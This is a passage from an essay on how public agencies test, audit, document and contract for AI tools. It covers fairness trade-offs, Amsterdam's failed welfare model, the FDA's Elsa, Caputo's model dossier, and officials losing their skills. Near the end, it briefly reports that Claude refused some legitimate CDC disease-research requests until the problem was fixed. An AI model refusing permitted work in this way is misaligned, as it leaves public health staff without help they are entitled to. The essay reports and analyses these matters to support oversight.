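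That cut spared many people an audit but did not necessarily make selection fairer. If the IRS halved the audit rates in the first row of the table, Black claimants would still be audited at nearly three times the rate of others. Any change in that ratio depends on the new scores and the pilots. In May 2025 the IRS had no results to report, and TIGTA found that it had no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity had also been unable to establish whether the changes would work.

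### Fairness measures that conflict

To set a goal, an agency must choose a measure, and the common ones conflict. The table compares two tools used on two groups of 100 operators. In group A, 40 operators have a serious breach, and in group B, 10 do. Each tool catches 80% of the breaches in both groups.

| | Tool with equal false alarm rates | Tool with equally reliable flags |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: breaches caught, of 40 | 32 | 32 |
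| Group A: compliant operators flagged, of 60 | 6 (10%) | 8 (13%) |
| Group A: share of flags that are right | 84% | 80% |
| Group B: breaches caught, of 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Group B: compliant operators flagged, of 90 | 9 (10%) | 2 (2%) |
| Group B: share of flags that are right | 47% | 80% |

If the inspectorate sets equal false alarm rates for both groups, more than half of the flags in group B are wrong. If it instead makes flags equally reliable, a compliant operator in group A is six times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Flagging the same number in each group doesn't solve the problem either. With 25 flags in each group, even a perfect tool would leave 15 breaches in group A unflagged and flag 15 compliant operators in group B.

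Better engineering can shrink these conflicts but can't remove them. If p is the share of a group in breach, c the share of breaches the tool catches, and v the share of flags that are right, then the share of compliant operators it flags is

c × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

When violation rates differ between groups, a tool that catches the same share of violations in each group, and whose flags are correct equally often, will have different false alarm rates unless it makes no false alarms. The agency has to decide which error matters most. False alarms deserve the most weight when a flag sets off an intrusive investigation, and missed violations deserve the most weight when they put workers or neighbours at risk. The agency also needs random inspections to estimate each group's violation rate, because enforcement records would give a skewed figure.

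### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam chose its measure in advance and tested Smart Check against it. The model scored new welfare applications so that the city could decide which to investigate for errors or fraud. The city gave access to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, who published their account in 2025.

The model used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and past benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. When the city tested it on past cases, it still wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people. After the developers gave some training cases more weight and others less, the gap largely disappeared in further tests.

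In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications for about three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, the reverse of its original bias. It was also no better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned it after spending about half a million euros.

This is how a staged test should end when a tool fails. Some may call the project a waste, but it cost far less than the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. It also shows that a good result on past cases can prove little. Those cases came from people whom officials had chosen to investigate, and new applicants may have differed from them. A council representing benefit recipients had objected to the project from early on, partly because it treated applicants as suspects. No test of accuracy or bias could have answered that objection, because it was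 about whether the city should score applicants at all.

### Tools that write text

An agency can test a ranking tool by comparing each site's score with what inspectors later find. To test a generative tool, it must first decide what counts as a mistake, because many different paragraphs would be acceptable. For the inspectorate's licensing tool, officials could take 300 old files and list the facts that any adequate summary must include, such as a failed gas test. They would then count the tool's omissions, invented facts and wrong recommendations separately.

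The test should check whether cited documents exist, which software can do, and whether they support the statements citing them, which a person usually has to judge. It should also include questions that the documents don't answer, because a tool that always gives an answer will sometimes make one up.

A tool can also answer the same question differently on different days. If it gets a question wrong 5% of the time, a tester who asks once will probably miss the error. Asking 20 times gives a 64% chance of seeing at least one error, and asking 60 times gives about a 95% chance. Testers should also vary the wording, and submit the same licence file under different operators' names to see whether the recommendation changes.

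The FDA's experience with Elsa, a generative AI assistant for its staff, shows why testing matters. The agency launched Elsa in June 2025 to help with tasks such as summarising reports of side effects and comparing drug labels. The following month, CNN reported that employees had seen it cite nonexistent studies and misrepresent real ones. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate, as other language models can, and the agency stressed that using it was voluntary.

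These accounts show that the errors happened, but not how often. An agency that reviews drugs is well placed to measure the error rate. It could give the assistant questions from completed reviews and have scientists mark the answers without knowing whether a colleague or the assistant wrote them. It could also record how long the marking took, since slow checking can cancel out the time saved. The FDA's later move to AI agents makes such testing more important, because errors accumulate over many steps. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the whole task is right only about 82% of the time.

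Even a thorough test can become outdated overnight, because a vendor can replace the model behind a tool without changing the tool's name or appearance. Agency staff can also make the test outdated by editing the tool's instructions or adding documents to its library. The contract should therefore let the agency stay on a fixed version, or at least require advance notice of changes, so that staff can rerun the full set of test questions before using a new version on real cases. Running a few dozen of the questions every morning would help catch unannounced changes. The agency should keep the questions secret from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the tool to pass them.

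## Who should audit an agency's AI, and what should courts review?

An agency can run all these tests and still suppress a bad result, as officials in Australia and the Netherlands suppressed legal warnings. So someone outside the team that built or bought the tool has to see the evidence. Five kinds of auditor could do this, but none is strong in every respect.

### Five kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Skill | Power to stop a system |
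|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit unit | Weak, since it answers to the agency's head | Best, with daily contact with staff and system | Knows the system, but may share its developers' assumptions | Only through the agency's head |
| Inspector general (US) | Fair, since it also reports to Congress | Legal right to the agency's records | Good on money and procedure, uneven on AI | None |
| National audit office | Strong, since it works for the legislature | Broad legal right to government records | Similar, with some technical specialists | None |
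| Data protection authority (EU) | Strong, by law | Can demand information and enter premises | Good on privacy law, weaker on accuracy | Can ban a use of personal data |
| Central review office | Independent of the agency, but not of the government | Whatever agencies must submit | Could pool scarce specialists | Yes, if agencies need its approval |

Internal reviewers can spot a problem first, but they have the least freedom to object. The IRS's AI policy makes the same official responsible for promoting the adoption of AI and for overseeing compliance with the rules on its risks, including independent reviews of all high-impact uses. Anyone with both jobs has a reason to be lenient with a popular tool.

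Inspectors general work inside US agencies but can take their findings to Congress. The president can dismiss them, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. National audit offices are harder for a government to silence, though they can only recommend changes.

EU data protection authorities have real but limited power. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly for its use of nationality in the childcare benefits system. The tax authority had already stopped scoring applicants that way, and the fine moved money from one public account to another. An earlier ban would have been more useful. The authorities also oversee only the use of personal data, so they couldn't stop a tool that does a poor job of ranking chemical companies from their inspection records.

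A central office could act before anyone is harmed, as Canada's Treasury Board can when a department seeks approval for a Level IV system. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo proposes such an office for the United States, modelled on the White House office that reviews major regulations. It would focus on systems that affect many people or are used in sensitive fields such as benefits and immigration. Caputo suggests putting it in that office or elsewhere in OMB, but OMB is also telling agencies to adopt AI faster.

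It would also be hard to make the office independent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. A new AI auditor in the executive branch would probably have no better protection. GAO is less exposed to dismissals by the president because it belongs to Congress.

Caputo would combine internal units, outside government auditors and central review. That seems right, because no one can both see a system every day and be fully independent of it.

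### What auditors found, and whether agencies changed

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) has examined government algorithms for several years. In 2022 it tested nine and found that only three met all its basic requirements. In 2024 it warned that agencies have an incentive not to class an AI system as high-risk, because high-risk systems face strict requirements under the EU's AI Act. American agencies have the same incentive to decide that a tool is not a "principal basis" for any decision.

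In 2026 the Court examined individual systems. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026), its annual audit of the finance ministry, concluded that the customs service needed to improve its algorithm for export checks. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026), the parallel audit of the justice ministry, covers iTrechter, a police system that applies profiles to data such as licence-plate camera readings.

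The auditors then answered questions from members of parliament about iTrechter in Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The police had never done a data protection impact assessment. They backed their choice of characteristics in each profile with objective information, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination. But they had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral characteristic mostly affects one group. Every profile the auditors examined had a clear purpose, and a public prosecutor reviewed the justifications. For about half the profiles, though, the police had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data or why they couldn't use something less intrusive.

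The auditors also couldn't always confirm that iTrechter was secure, because parts of the software were so old that the police couldn't show they had ordinary protections. The police intend to replace iTrechter. A modern application should fix the security problem, but it could discriminate in the same way if it runs the same profiles. The Court can follow up on problems like these because it audits ministries every year. It has already said that its next audit will assess whether the justice ministry's measures against two other IT weaknesses worked.

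In the United States, the tax inspector general, TIGTA, has audited the IRS's AI several times. Its September 2026 report concerned checks on the data behind high-impact models. IRS managers and data scientists told the auditors that they had done the checks, but Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reports that only one of the five use cases had documents describing the testing. Managers admitted that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made record-keeping a priority.

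Five cases are too few to give a rate for the whole agency. The finding is still serious, because an auditor can't distinguish a check that nobody wrote down from one that nobody did. Nor does the report show how often the IRS's models are wrong. In July, TIGTA had found a similar gap in the agency's taxpayer chatbots. The IRS's performance data were so unreliable that it could not properly tell whether the chatbots worked, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*

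The IRS agreed to standardise and document its data checks, and said it had already done so. It also promised to finish the impact assessments for its deployed high-impact tools by November 2026, about seven months after OMB's deadline. OMB had told agencies to stop using tools that missed the deadline, but TIGTA cannot enforce that rule. The IRS has been slow to carry out earlier recommendations. Those from TIGTA's 2025 audit of case selection were still open in January 2026. The IRS also accepted eight recommendations from GAO, including one to plan how to fill gaps in AI skills. GAO listed all eight as open pending an update due in autumn 2026.

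The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms and guarantees their loans, published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024 despite a legal duty to do so, MeriTalk reports. Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses. Yet the agency had used a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021, FedScoop notes, though it has since dropped the tool. In May, GAO recommended that the SBA set up procedures for meeting the inventory rules.

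Four months later the SBA's inspector general found a pilot for detecting loan fraud that was missing from the new inventory. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact. SBA managers said it wasn't, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The managers' position looks weak, because OMB presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-impact. If the pilot was small and short, the agency could have avoided the dispute by seeking the exemption for pilots.

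The inspector general also found that the SBA had not convened its AI governance board, finished its AI strategy or written a policy on generative AI. The SBA accepted all six recommendations, and the inspector general will close them after seeing evidence that the agency has carried them out. The SBA now publishes an inventory, but a fraud tool was still missing from it.

The Australian National Audit Office reached a similar view of the country's tax office in 2025, judging its arrangements for governing AI only partly effective. It found that about three-quarters of the models in use had no completed data ethics assessment. The tax office agreed to all seven of the audit office's recommendations.

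Agencies readily agree to audit recommendations, partly because they lose nothing by agreeing. Auditors who can't stop a system could at least ask the agency to name a date on which it will suspend the system if the recommended work isn't finished. Parliament or Congress could then check on that date whether the agency had finished the work or suspended the system.

### What evidence has to survive

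An auditor who examines a decision two years later can see only what the agency kept. In the United States, the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) decides how the law on federal records applies. Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memorandum of 21 August 2026, starts from the position that using an AI platform does not by itself create a record. Whether the material becomes a record depends on what officials do with it afterwards, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it or putting it into an agency system.

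| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system and shared or used officially | Kept only for the user's convenience |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Query results that nobody uses |
| Logs of queries and answers | Captured and used officially, as in an investigation | Switched on by one employee as a memory aid |
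| Meeting summaries | Circulated, or serving as the official account | Private notes |
| Software | Written by or for the agency, or heavily modified | Ordinary commercial products |

NARA adds that an agency has not necessarily "received" material that is only stored on the servers of a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. Agencies may also destroy some AI records early, including intermediate ones that a later record replaces. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports that each agency is mainly responsible for deciding what is a record, and that AI tools have more than 3.4 million users across the government.

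Agencies don't need to archive a request to shorten an email. But suppose an official pastes a licence file into a chatbot, asks whether to refuse the application, reads the answer and then writes the refusal in their own words. The official relied on the answer, which suggests that it is a record. Yet if nobody saved the exchange in an agency system, it doesn't fit NARA's examples of prompts and outputs that agencies should keep. The applicant's lawyer would then find no sign in the refusal that the official had used AI.

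Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI use. NARA could reply that it is describing existing law, which already requires agencies to document their decisions adequately and to make scrutiny by Congress possible. NARA also gives an example of an agency that goes further by requiring staff who answer freedom-of-information requests to keep the prompts they used to search for documents. Ramzanali and Mullins are still right about the likely effect, because an agency that wants fewer records can save less.

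For a tool that affects people's rights, an auditor needs to be able to replay the decision. This requires a record of the exact input the system received, the model's version and settings, the agency's standing instructions to it, the output, and what the official saw and then did. The auditor also needs the results of the agency's tests, including the bad ones. Storing these logs is cheap, but they hold medical and financial details that thieves would want, so agencies should restrict access and eventually delete them. They should keep them for years first because disputes can last a long time. Australia approved its second Robodebt settlement eleven years after the scheme began.

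The treatment of commercial software leaves a more awkward gap. If a vendor retires an unmodified model, the agency may have perfect logs of its answers but no way to run new queries on it. The agency can secure continued access only by contract.

### A file for judges to read

Courts can order an agency to act, which most auditors can't, but judges have no way to tell a good model from a bad one. US courts normally review an agency's decision on its administrative record, which sets out the information and alternatives the agency considered and its reasons. Caputo points out that when a large model produces a decision, the reasons exist, if anywhere, in internal activity that people can't yet interpret. Requiring the agency to explain the output anyway encourages it to make up a plausible explanation afterwards.

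Caputo would instead add a "Model and System Dossier" to the record whenever an agency adopts an AI system that it will rely on to make rules or decide cases. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to recommend approving or refusing 100,000 disability claims a year. Its dossier would contain nine elements:

1. The system's identity and role, including whether it advises or decides, which cases officials review, and whether they ever use their freedom to disagree.
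2. The sources of its training data and of the data it handles in use, with any known gaps.
3. Its measured performance, such as error rates and consistency, broken down by type of claim and group of claimants.
4. The results of attempts to make it fail, using unusual claims or hostile inputs, and the agency's reasons for going ahead despite any weakness it couldn't fix.
5. A plan for monitoring drift, with thresholds that trigger a review. Caputo's example is a model trained before the pandemic that then meets claims involving long COVID.
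6. Whatever helps to reconstruct an individual decision, such as citations to the claimant's file, and the known limits of that evidence.
7. A log of changes to the model, its data and the surrounding software, with reasons.
8. The names of the officials who own the system, approve changes to it and handle problems.
9. The vendor's terms, including the agency's audit rights and any trade secrets. If the vendor withholds something, the agency must say what and why.

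Agencies would write more for a system that recommends refusing benefits than for one that sorts the post. Much of the list overlaps with what M-25-21 already requires, but putting the dossier in the record would let a claimant who was refused benefits argue in court that the agency tested the system badly or ignored a known fault.

Outside auditors matter more than judges for targeting tools such as the invented inspectorate's ranking tool. The dossier would be less useful there because the tool neither makes a rule nor decides a case. American courts also presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, so neighbours of an uninspected plant would rarely get far enough in a lawsuit to request the dossier.

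### When an update raises refusals from 20% to 26%

Suppose the benefits agency updates its model, and the share of claims refused rises from 20% to 26%. The agency now refuses 6,000 more claims a year, although no legislator or official has changed the rules on who qualifies. Caputo would use four factors to assess whether the change is material.

The first is its effect on outcomes. Caputo would presume that an update is material if it moves the results by more than a threshold set in advance, but gives no figure. This update would exceed a threshold of two percentage points but not one of ten, so whoever sets the threshold largely decides how much scrutiny updates receive.

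The agency first has to check whether the update caused the rise in refusals, because the claims themselves may have changed. It can run both versions on the same 10,000 old claims. Suppose the old version refuses 2,000 of them and the new one refuses 2,600. The net increase is 600, but 1,200 decisions have changed, because the new version refuses 900 claims that the old one approved and approves 300 that the old one refused. Experienced officials then decide those 1,200 claims afresh.

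| Where the two versions disagree | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 900 claims newly refused | 500 | 400 |
| 300 claims newly approved | 250 | 50 |

The new version corrects 750 mistakes and makes 450 new ones, so accuracy rises by three percentage points. But it wrongly refuses 400 eligible people whom the old version approved, and approves only 250 whom the old version wrongly refused. That leaves 150 more eligible people without benefits. Over a full year the figure would be 1,500. Auditors who reported only accuracy would call this update an improvement.

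An agency that uses AI to decide disability claims has to judge how bad it is to refuse a disabled person compared with paying someone who doesn't qualify. Caputo worries that agencies will use a technical system to disguise such value judgements, and would require them to state on the record which errors they chose to tolerate. This is one of the most useful parts of the proposal, because claimants and legislators could then challenge that choice.

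The second factor is whether outcomes differ between groups. The average of 26% could conceal a rise from 22% to 40% among the fifth of claimants with mental illnesses, but only from 19.5% to 22.5% among everyone else.

The third is whether the model's reasoning has changed. If it used to rely on work history and now relies on medical evidence, claimants need to know, even if the refusal rate stays the same. Caputo suggests comparing the model's internal activity on a fixed set of cases before and after the update, but this is a poor trigger because almost any retraining will change that activity. Staff could more easily alter one fact in a test claim, such as the number of years worked, and see whether the recommendation changes.

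The fourth factor is a change in the model's basic design. Moving to a different architecture might warrant more scrutiny than retraining the existing model on new data.

This update would be material under any sensible threshold, so the agency would have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect. Caputo says this is less onerous than the full process for changing a regulation, in which an agency publishes a proposal and answers public comments. But he also says that a model change amends the agency's rule if it materially alters the standard the agency applies, and should then go through the existing process for amendments. It isn't clear which process would apply to this update, so the agency could face either a few weeks' notice or a year or more of work.

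It seems fair to require an agency to give notice and an explanation before it releases a change to its AI system, because the change can affect every decision at once. An agency might object that it doesn't have to hold a public consultation when its human examiners become stricter over time. That is true, but a hundred examiners seldom all change their minds at the same time.

### What judges would defer to

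Caputo calls the rule for courts "deference to audit". Judges would presume that the technical part of an agency's decisions was reasonable if the agency had produced the dossier, tested and monitored the system, logged changes to it and obtained independent confirmation that the agency met the audit standards. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the agency's tests had missed, but not by asserting that AI in general is untrustworthy. Judges would be more sceptical of an agency that skipped the audit.

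Agencies now write defensively because they can't predict what a court will want. The presumption would give them a definite benefit for testing properly, which is a good incentive. It would also suit the current Supreme Court better than older forms of deference do. In 2024 the Court stopped judges from deferring to agencies' readings of the law, and Caputo hopes it will be more receptive to checks that others can verify than to claims of expertise.

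If a court found the benefits update unlawful, it would have to choose a remedy. Cancelling every decision would leave 100,000 people without one, including the 74,000 whose claims the agency had approved. Caputo generally prefers to let decisions stand while the agency repairs the fault, unless the system has systematically refused eligible people. He also allows for targeted orders. If the agency still has the old version, a judge could order it to rerun the year's claims through that version and have officials reconsider the roughly 9,000 refused claims that the old version would have approved. If a vendor claims that its test results are trade secrets, the court could let the claimant's experts read them in confidence.

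### Could it turn into more paperwork?

Caputo raises this objection himself, since much of his article blames accumulated procedure for slow government. He replies first that agencies and courts will take up AI through their existing procedures or not at all. This is realistic, but it doesn't make those procedures less burdensome.

Caputo's second reply is that one evaluation of a system can serve for many decisions, so the work of oversight could grow more slowly than the amount of work the system does. He acknowledges that if it doesn't, the dossier becomes another layer of procedure and the proposal fails. Suppose a thorough evaluation of the benefits model takes 4,000 hours. Spread over 100,000 claims a year, that is 2.4 minutes a claim. If the vendor replaces the model four times a year and each change is material enough to require a new evaluation, it is nearly ten minutes. The argument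 therefore holds for stable systems that handle many similar cases, but it is much weaker for a tool that changes every quarter or handles a few hundred unusual cases.

An agency can also complete all nine elements and learn nothing from them. Judges who can't assess a test may well favor the agency with the most paperwork. The IRS case shows the opposite problem, since staff say they did the work but can't prove it. A court could guard against both by asking for a few results that are hard to fake, such as the error rate an outside team finds on cases the agency did not choose.

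Ensuring that auditors are skilled and independent is harder, and Caputo's answers here are less developed. He accepts that internal auditors may share their colleagues' blind spots. He also accepts that GAO, the inspectors general and the government's AI standards centre would need more money and technical staff, but he doesn't say what should happen until they have them. He would let OMB define what an audit must include, so the president's own staff could decide how little testing the president's agencies must do to earn deference from the courts.

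Robodebt shows how deference could shield a bad decision. Under a careless version of Caputo's rule, the government could have cited the misled Ombudsman's 2017 report against every claimant who challenged a debt. Caputo would leave questions of law to judges, so a court could still have struck the scheme down. But a technical audit might have confirmed that the software averaged incomes as its designers intended, and a claimant with a few payslips would have struggled to explain what was wrong with that.

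The presumption should therefore cover only what an outside auditor tested on the version of the system that made the decision, and it should lapse if the agency withheld evidence. It also shouldn't apply to the facts of an individual claim. A system that is right 97% of the time still gets 3,000 of 100,000 claims wrong, and its average accuracy is no evidence that a particular claimant can work.

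### Auditors who use AI

Caputo's third reply is that AI may eventually let overseers check substance and rely less on procedure. Developers might verify that a model pursues a statute's aims, researchers might learn to read its internal reasoning, and AI auditors might examine every decision instead of a sample. He calls this speculative and lists ways it could fall short. AI auditing is the closest to practice. A second model could reread all 100,000 claims and flag suspicious ones for officials, who would otherwise never look at most of them.

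Auditors have begun to use AI for simpler work. The Veterans Affairs inspectors mentioned earlier use Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and Graham reports that they give it interviews, documents and their physical observations of healthcare facilities. Auditors are short of staff too, and a tool that finds the same complaint in forty interviews could help them a lot. But an omission does extra harm in an audit, because the published report will reassure people who should be worried.

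When auditors use AI to audit AI, both systems may make the same mistakes, especially if they run on the same underlying model, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. Auditors can reduce this risk by using a different model and reading some cases that neither system flagged. They also need to keep their own prompts and outputs, for the same reasons as the agencies they inspect. US government auditing standards already require another organisation to review each audit office's work at least once every three years, and those reviewers could check a sample of the AI summaries against the original transcripts.

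## What must an agency still be able to do for itself?

An outside auditor can tell an agency that its tool is failing, but the agency's officials have to understand the finding and act on it. If they have lost the skills to do the work without the tool, they may keep using it even if they agree with the audit.

### Working back from a licence file

The abilities an agency must keep depend on what it uses AI for, so this section follows the invented inspectorate's licensing tool from purchase to withdrawal.

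Before buying a tool, the inspectorate's own staff have to write down what it is for and which mistakes matter most, because a vendor would tend to describe what its product already does well. Staff then have to test the tool on the inspectorate's own files. When an operator appeals against a refusal, an official has to defend it from the evidence. While the tool is in use, staff have to notice when it goes wrong, and someone needs the authority and the password to switch it off without calling the vendor, even outside office hours. Staff also have to be able to decide licences while the tool is off.

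| Ability | The least the inspectorate needs | What it can share with other agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Specify a tool | An experienced licensing official and a capable buyer | Model specifications and contract clauses |
| Test it | A part-time analyst, and officials to mark the answers | Test software and specialist reviewers |
| Explain and defend decisions | Officials who could decide the file themselves, and a lawyer | Very little |
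| Notice failure | The analyst, and an easy way for staff to report odd results | Warnings from other users of the same tool |
| Switch it off | A named official and a deputy, both with access | Nothing |
| Work without it | Enough practised officials for the urgent files | Reserve staff from similar agencies |

Few of these people are AI specialists. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, distinguishes AI talent, such as data scientists, from "AI-enabling" talent, which includes buyers, privacy experts and people who know the agency's field. The inspectorate mostly needs the second kind. It could manage with one good analyst, but it needs officials who know what a failed gas test means.

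Small agencies still struggle. Langevin points out that M-25-21 leaves each agency to build its own compliance system, and that some chief AI officers have another job and little support. When she wrote, the agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, was still working out its waiver procedures. The Ministry for Regulation tells New Zealand's regulators to check for a suitable shared government tool before buying one. Supervisors can also learn from each other through networks such as the European working group of AI authorities, which UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025) credits with helping members prepare faster. Those networks mostly discuss companies' AI, but members could also warn each other about faults in the tools they use themselves, such as a popular summarising tool that skips attachments.

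If thirty agencies run their tools on one shared platform, a single fault or political decision can stop the tools at all thirty.

### How many specialists governments have

Brookings counted more than 56,000 US federal job listings for technical staff since 2016, of which only about 1,600, just under 3%, mentioned AI skills. Listings that mentioned AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, during a hiring drive under President Biden. From the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. That last count may be slightly narrower than the earlier ones, but listings clearly fell.

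The job cuts of early 2025 probably made the shortage worse. Agencies can dismiss staff more easily during probation, which lasts up to three years at some agencies, and many of the new AI specialists had been hired less than a year before the cuts. Brookings could not determine how many left. The Trump administration has since announced the US Tech Force, which will bring in technologists for two years at a time. That is long enough to build a tool, but its builders may have left by the time its performance starts to drift.

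Financial supervisors report similar gaps. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues describe a survey of 148 supervisors, published in December 2025, in which 56% said they had limited capacity to supervise new technology at the firms they oversee and 54% said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools and models. Only about 18% of supervisors and central banks had a clear AI strategy. These are self-assessments, and a company that helped run the survey owns a platform for supervisory technology, so it has some interest in finding a gap.

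The shortage is less worrying where supervisors use little AI. 2% of the authorities had generative AI in sustained use, while 30% of financial firms said they had fully deployed it. A supervisor with one small pilot doesn't need a large team to check it. The risk grows if supervisors rush to catch up with firms before hiring anyone who can test what they buy.

Governments can recruit AI specialists when they try hard enough. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, began in 2023 with £100 million, while its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with up to $10 million from Congress. The British institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, far above ordinary civil service pay, and has hired researchers from leading AI companies. It also attracts specialists with early access to new models and colleagues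 who do the same work.

A licensing inspectorate has little to offer a researcher who can test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and the researcher would probably find its work dull. It makes more sense for a government to keep such people in a central team and lend them to agencies. They could help the inspectorate design a test, but its own officials would still have to mark the answers.

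### Do professionals lose their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the drop. But the drop appeared within months, among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

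Pilots have used automation for longer than regulators have used AI. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and turned the automation off. The pilots' manual flying was a little rusty but mostly good. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where they were without the map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

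*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes the case closest to office work, a Finnish accounting firm that used software for years to manage clients' fixed assets and then dropped it. The staff and their managers discovered only then that the accountants no longer understood the work well enough to do it themselves. Nobody had reason to notice earlier because the software had kept producing correct accounts.

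None of these studies followed inspectors or caseworkers, so the comparison needs some care. A tool can rank kitchens for inspection, but the inspector still has to walk round each one and look behind the fryers, so that skill should survive, much as the pilots could still fly. The inspectorate is more likely to lose the ability to judge which sites deserve a visit. Licensing officials, who resemble the accountants more than the doctors, are more at risk of losing their skills because the tool takes over the work of reading a file and identifying what is missing.

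An agency can accept the loss of some skills, such as quick long division, which few officials can still do. But it matters if officials lose a skill they need to check an AI tool, or one the agency would need at short notice if the tool disappeared.

### Where experienced officials come from

Beginners who rely on AI can fail to learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who only had it write the code.

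Agencies have traditionally trained people by giving them routine cases. A new licensing official might spend a year on simple renewals and, after a few hundred, recognise an odd one immediately. Those renewals are also the easiest work to automate. Matthew Beane (2019) saw something similar in hospitals that adopted surgical robots. In open surgery the senior surgeon needed the trainee's help, but one surgeon could operate the robot alone, so most trainees watched and got little practice.

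The damage takes years to appear. Suppose the inspectorate needs 12 senior officials and two retire each year. Recruits take six years to become senior and half leave before then, so it hires four a year. Then it buys the licensing tool, which leaves little routine work, and it cuts hiring to one a year. For six years it still has 12 senior officials, because earlier recruits are moving up. After that, every two years it gains one senior official and loses four. Ten years after the cut, only six are left, and anyone hired in response will take another six years to become senior.

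Many employers may be cutting back on junior staff. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in US payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused. If it continues, an agency will find it harder to hire experienced people from elsewhere instead of training its own.

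AI may also shorten the training. A good assistant could show a recruit fifty unusual files in a month, whereas an ordinary year might bring only five. The inspectorate could have recruits decide each file first, then compare their answer with the tool's and a senior official's. This takes staff time, which managers should subtract when they count the tool's savings.

### What to put in the contract

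Most agencies buy their AI. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed US federal uses for which agencies said how they had built the system. Agencies didn't give this detail for more than half of all listed uses, so the true share could differ. For projects not yet deployed, in-house work and contracting were about equally common. Agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, or they may be able to build prototypes but need contractors to make them work for thousands of people.

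The Ministry for Regulation gives regulators a sensible list of contract terms. Applied to the inspectorate, they would work roughly like this:

- **Audit rights.** The inspectorate and its outside auditors may run their own tests, see the logs and publish the results. For decisions that affect people's rights, the vendor should also be able to explain the tool's outputs in terms that officials understand.
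- **Notice of changes.** The vendor keeps the current version available for, say, 90 days after announcing a new one.
- **Data.** The inspectorate can get at its files and the tool's outputs at any time, knows where the vendor stores them, and forbids the vendor to train other products on operators' trade secrets.
- **Portability.** The inspectorate can take away its instructions, document library and logs in a common format. It may not be able to take a model that the vendor has tuned, so it should at least own the examples the vendor used to tune it.
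- **Price.** The contract limits increases, and the inspectorate may leave if the cost becomes unsustainable.
- **Exit.** The vendor keeps the service running during a handover, explains to its successor how everything fits together, and then deletes the data.

An agency should also read the vendor's rules on acceptable use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some of its requests. The CDC studies dangerous diseases, so its legitimate questions can look alarming. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Similarly, an inspectorate that licenses chemical plants should include files about toxic gases in its tests.

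Prices deserve attention because the early ones were so low. In 2025 several AI companies offered their models to US agencies for $1 under OneGov, a bulk-buying scheme of the General Services Administration (GSA). Will (2026) reports in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that OpenAI's $1 offer has since given way to discounted pricing based on use, which runs to the end of 2028. USAi, a GSA platform for agencies to try different models, is no longer free either.

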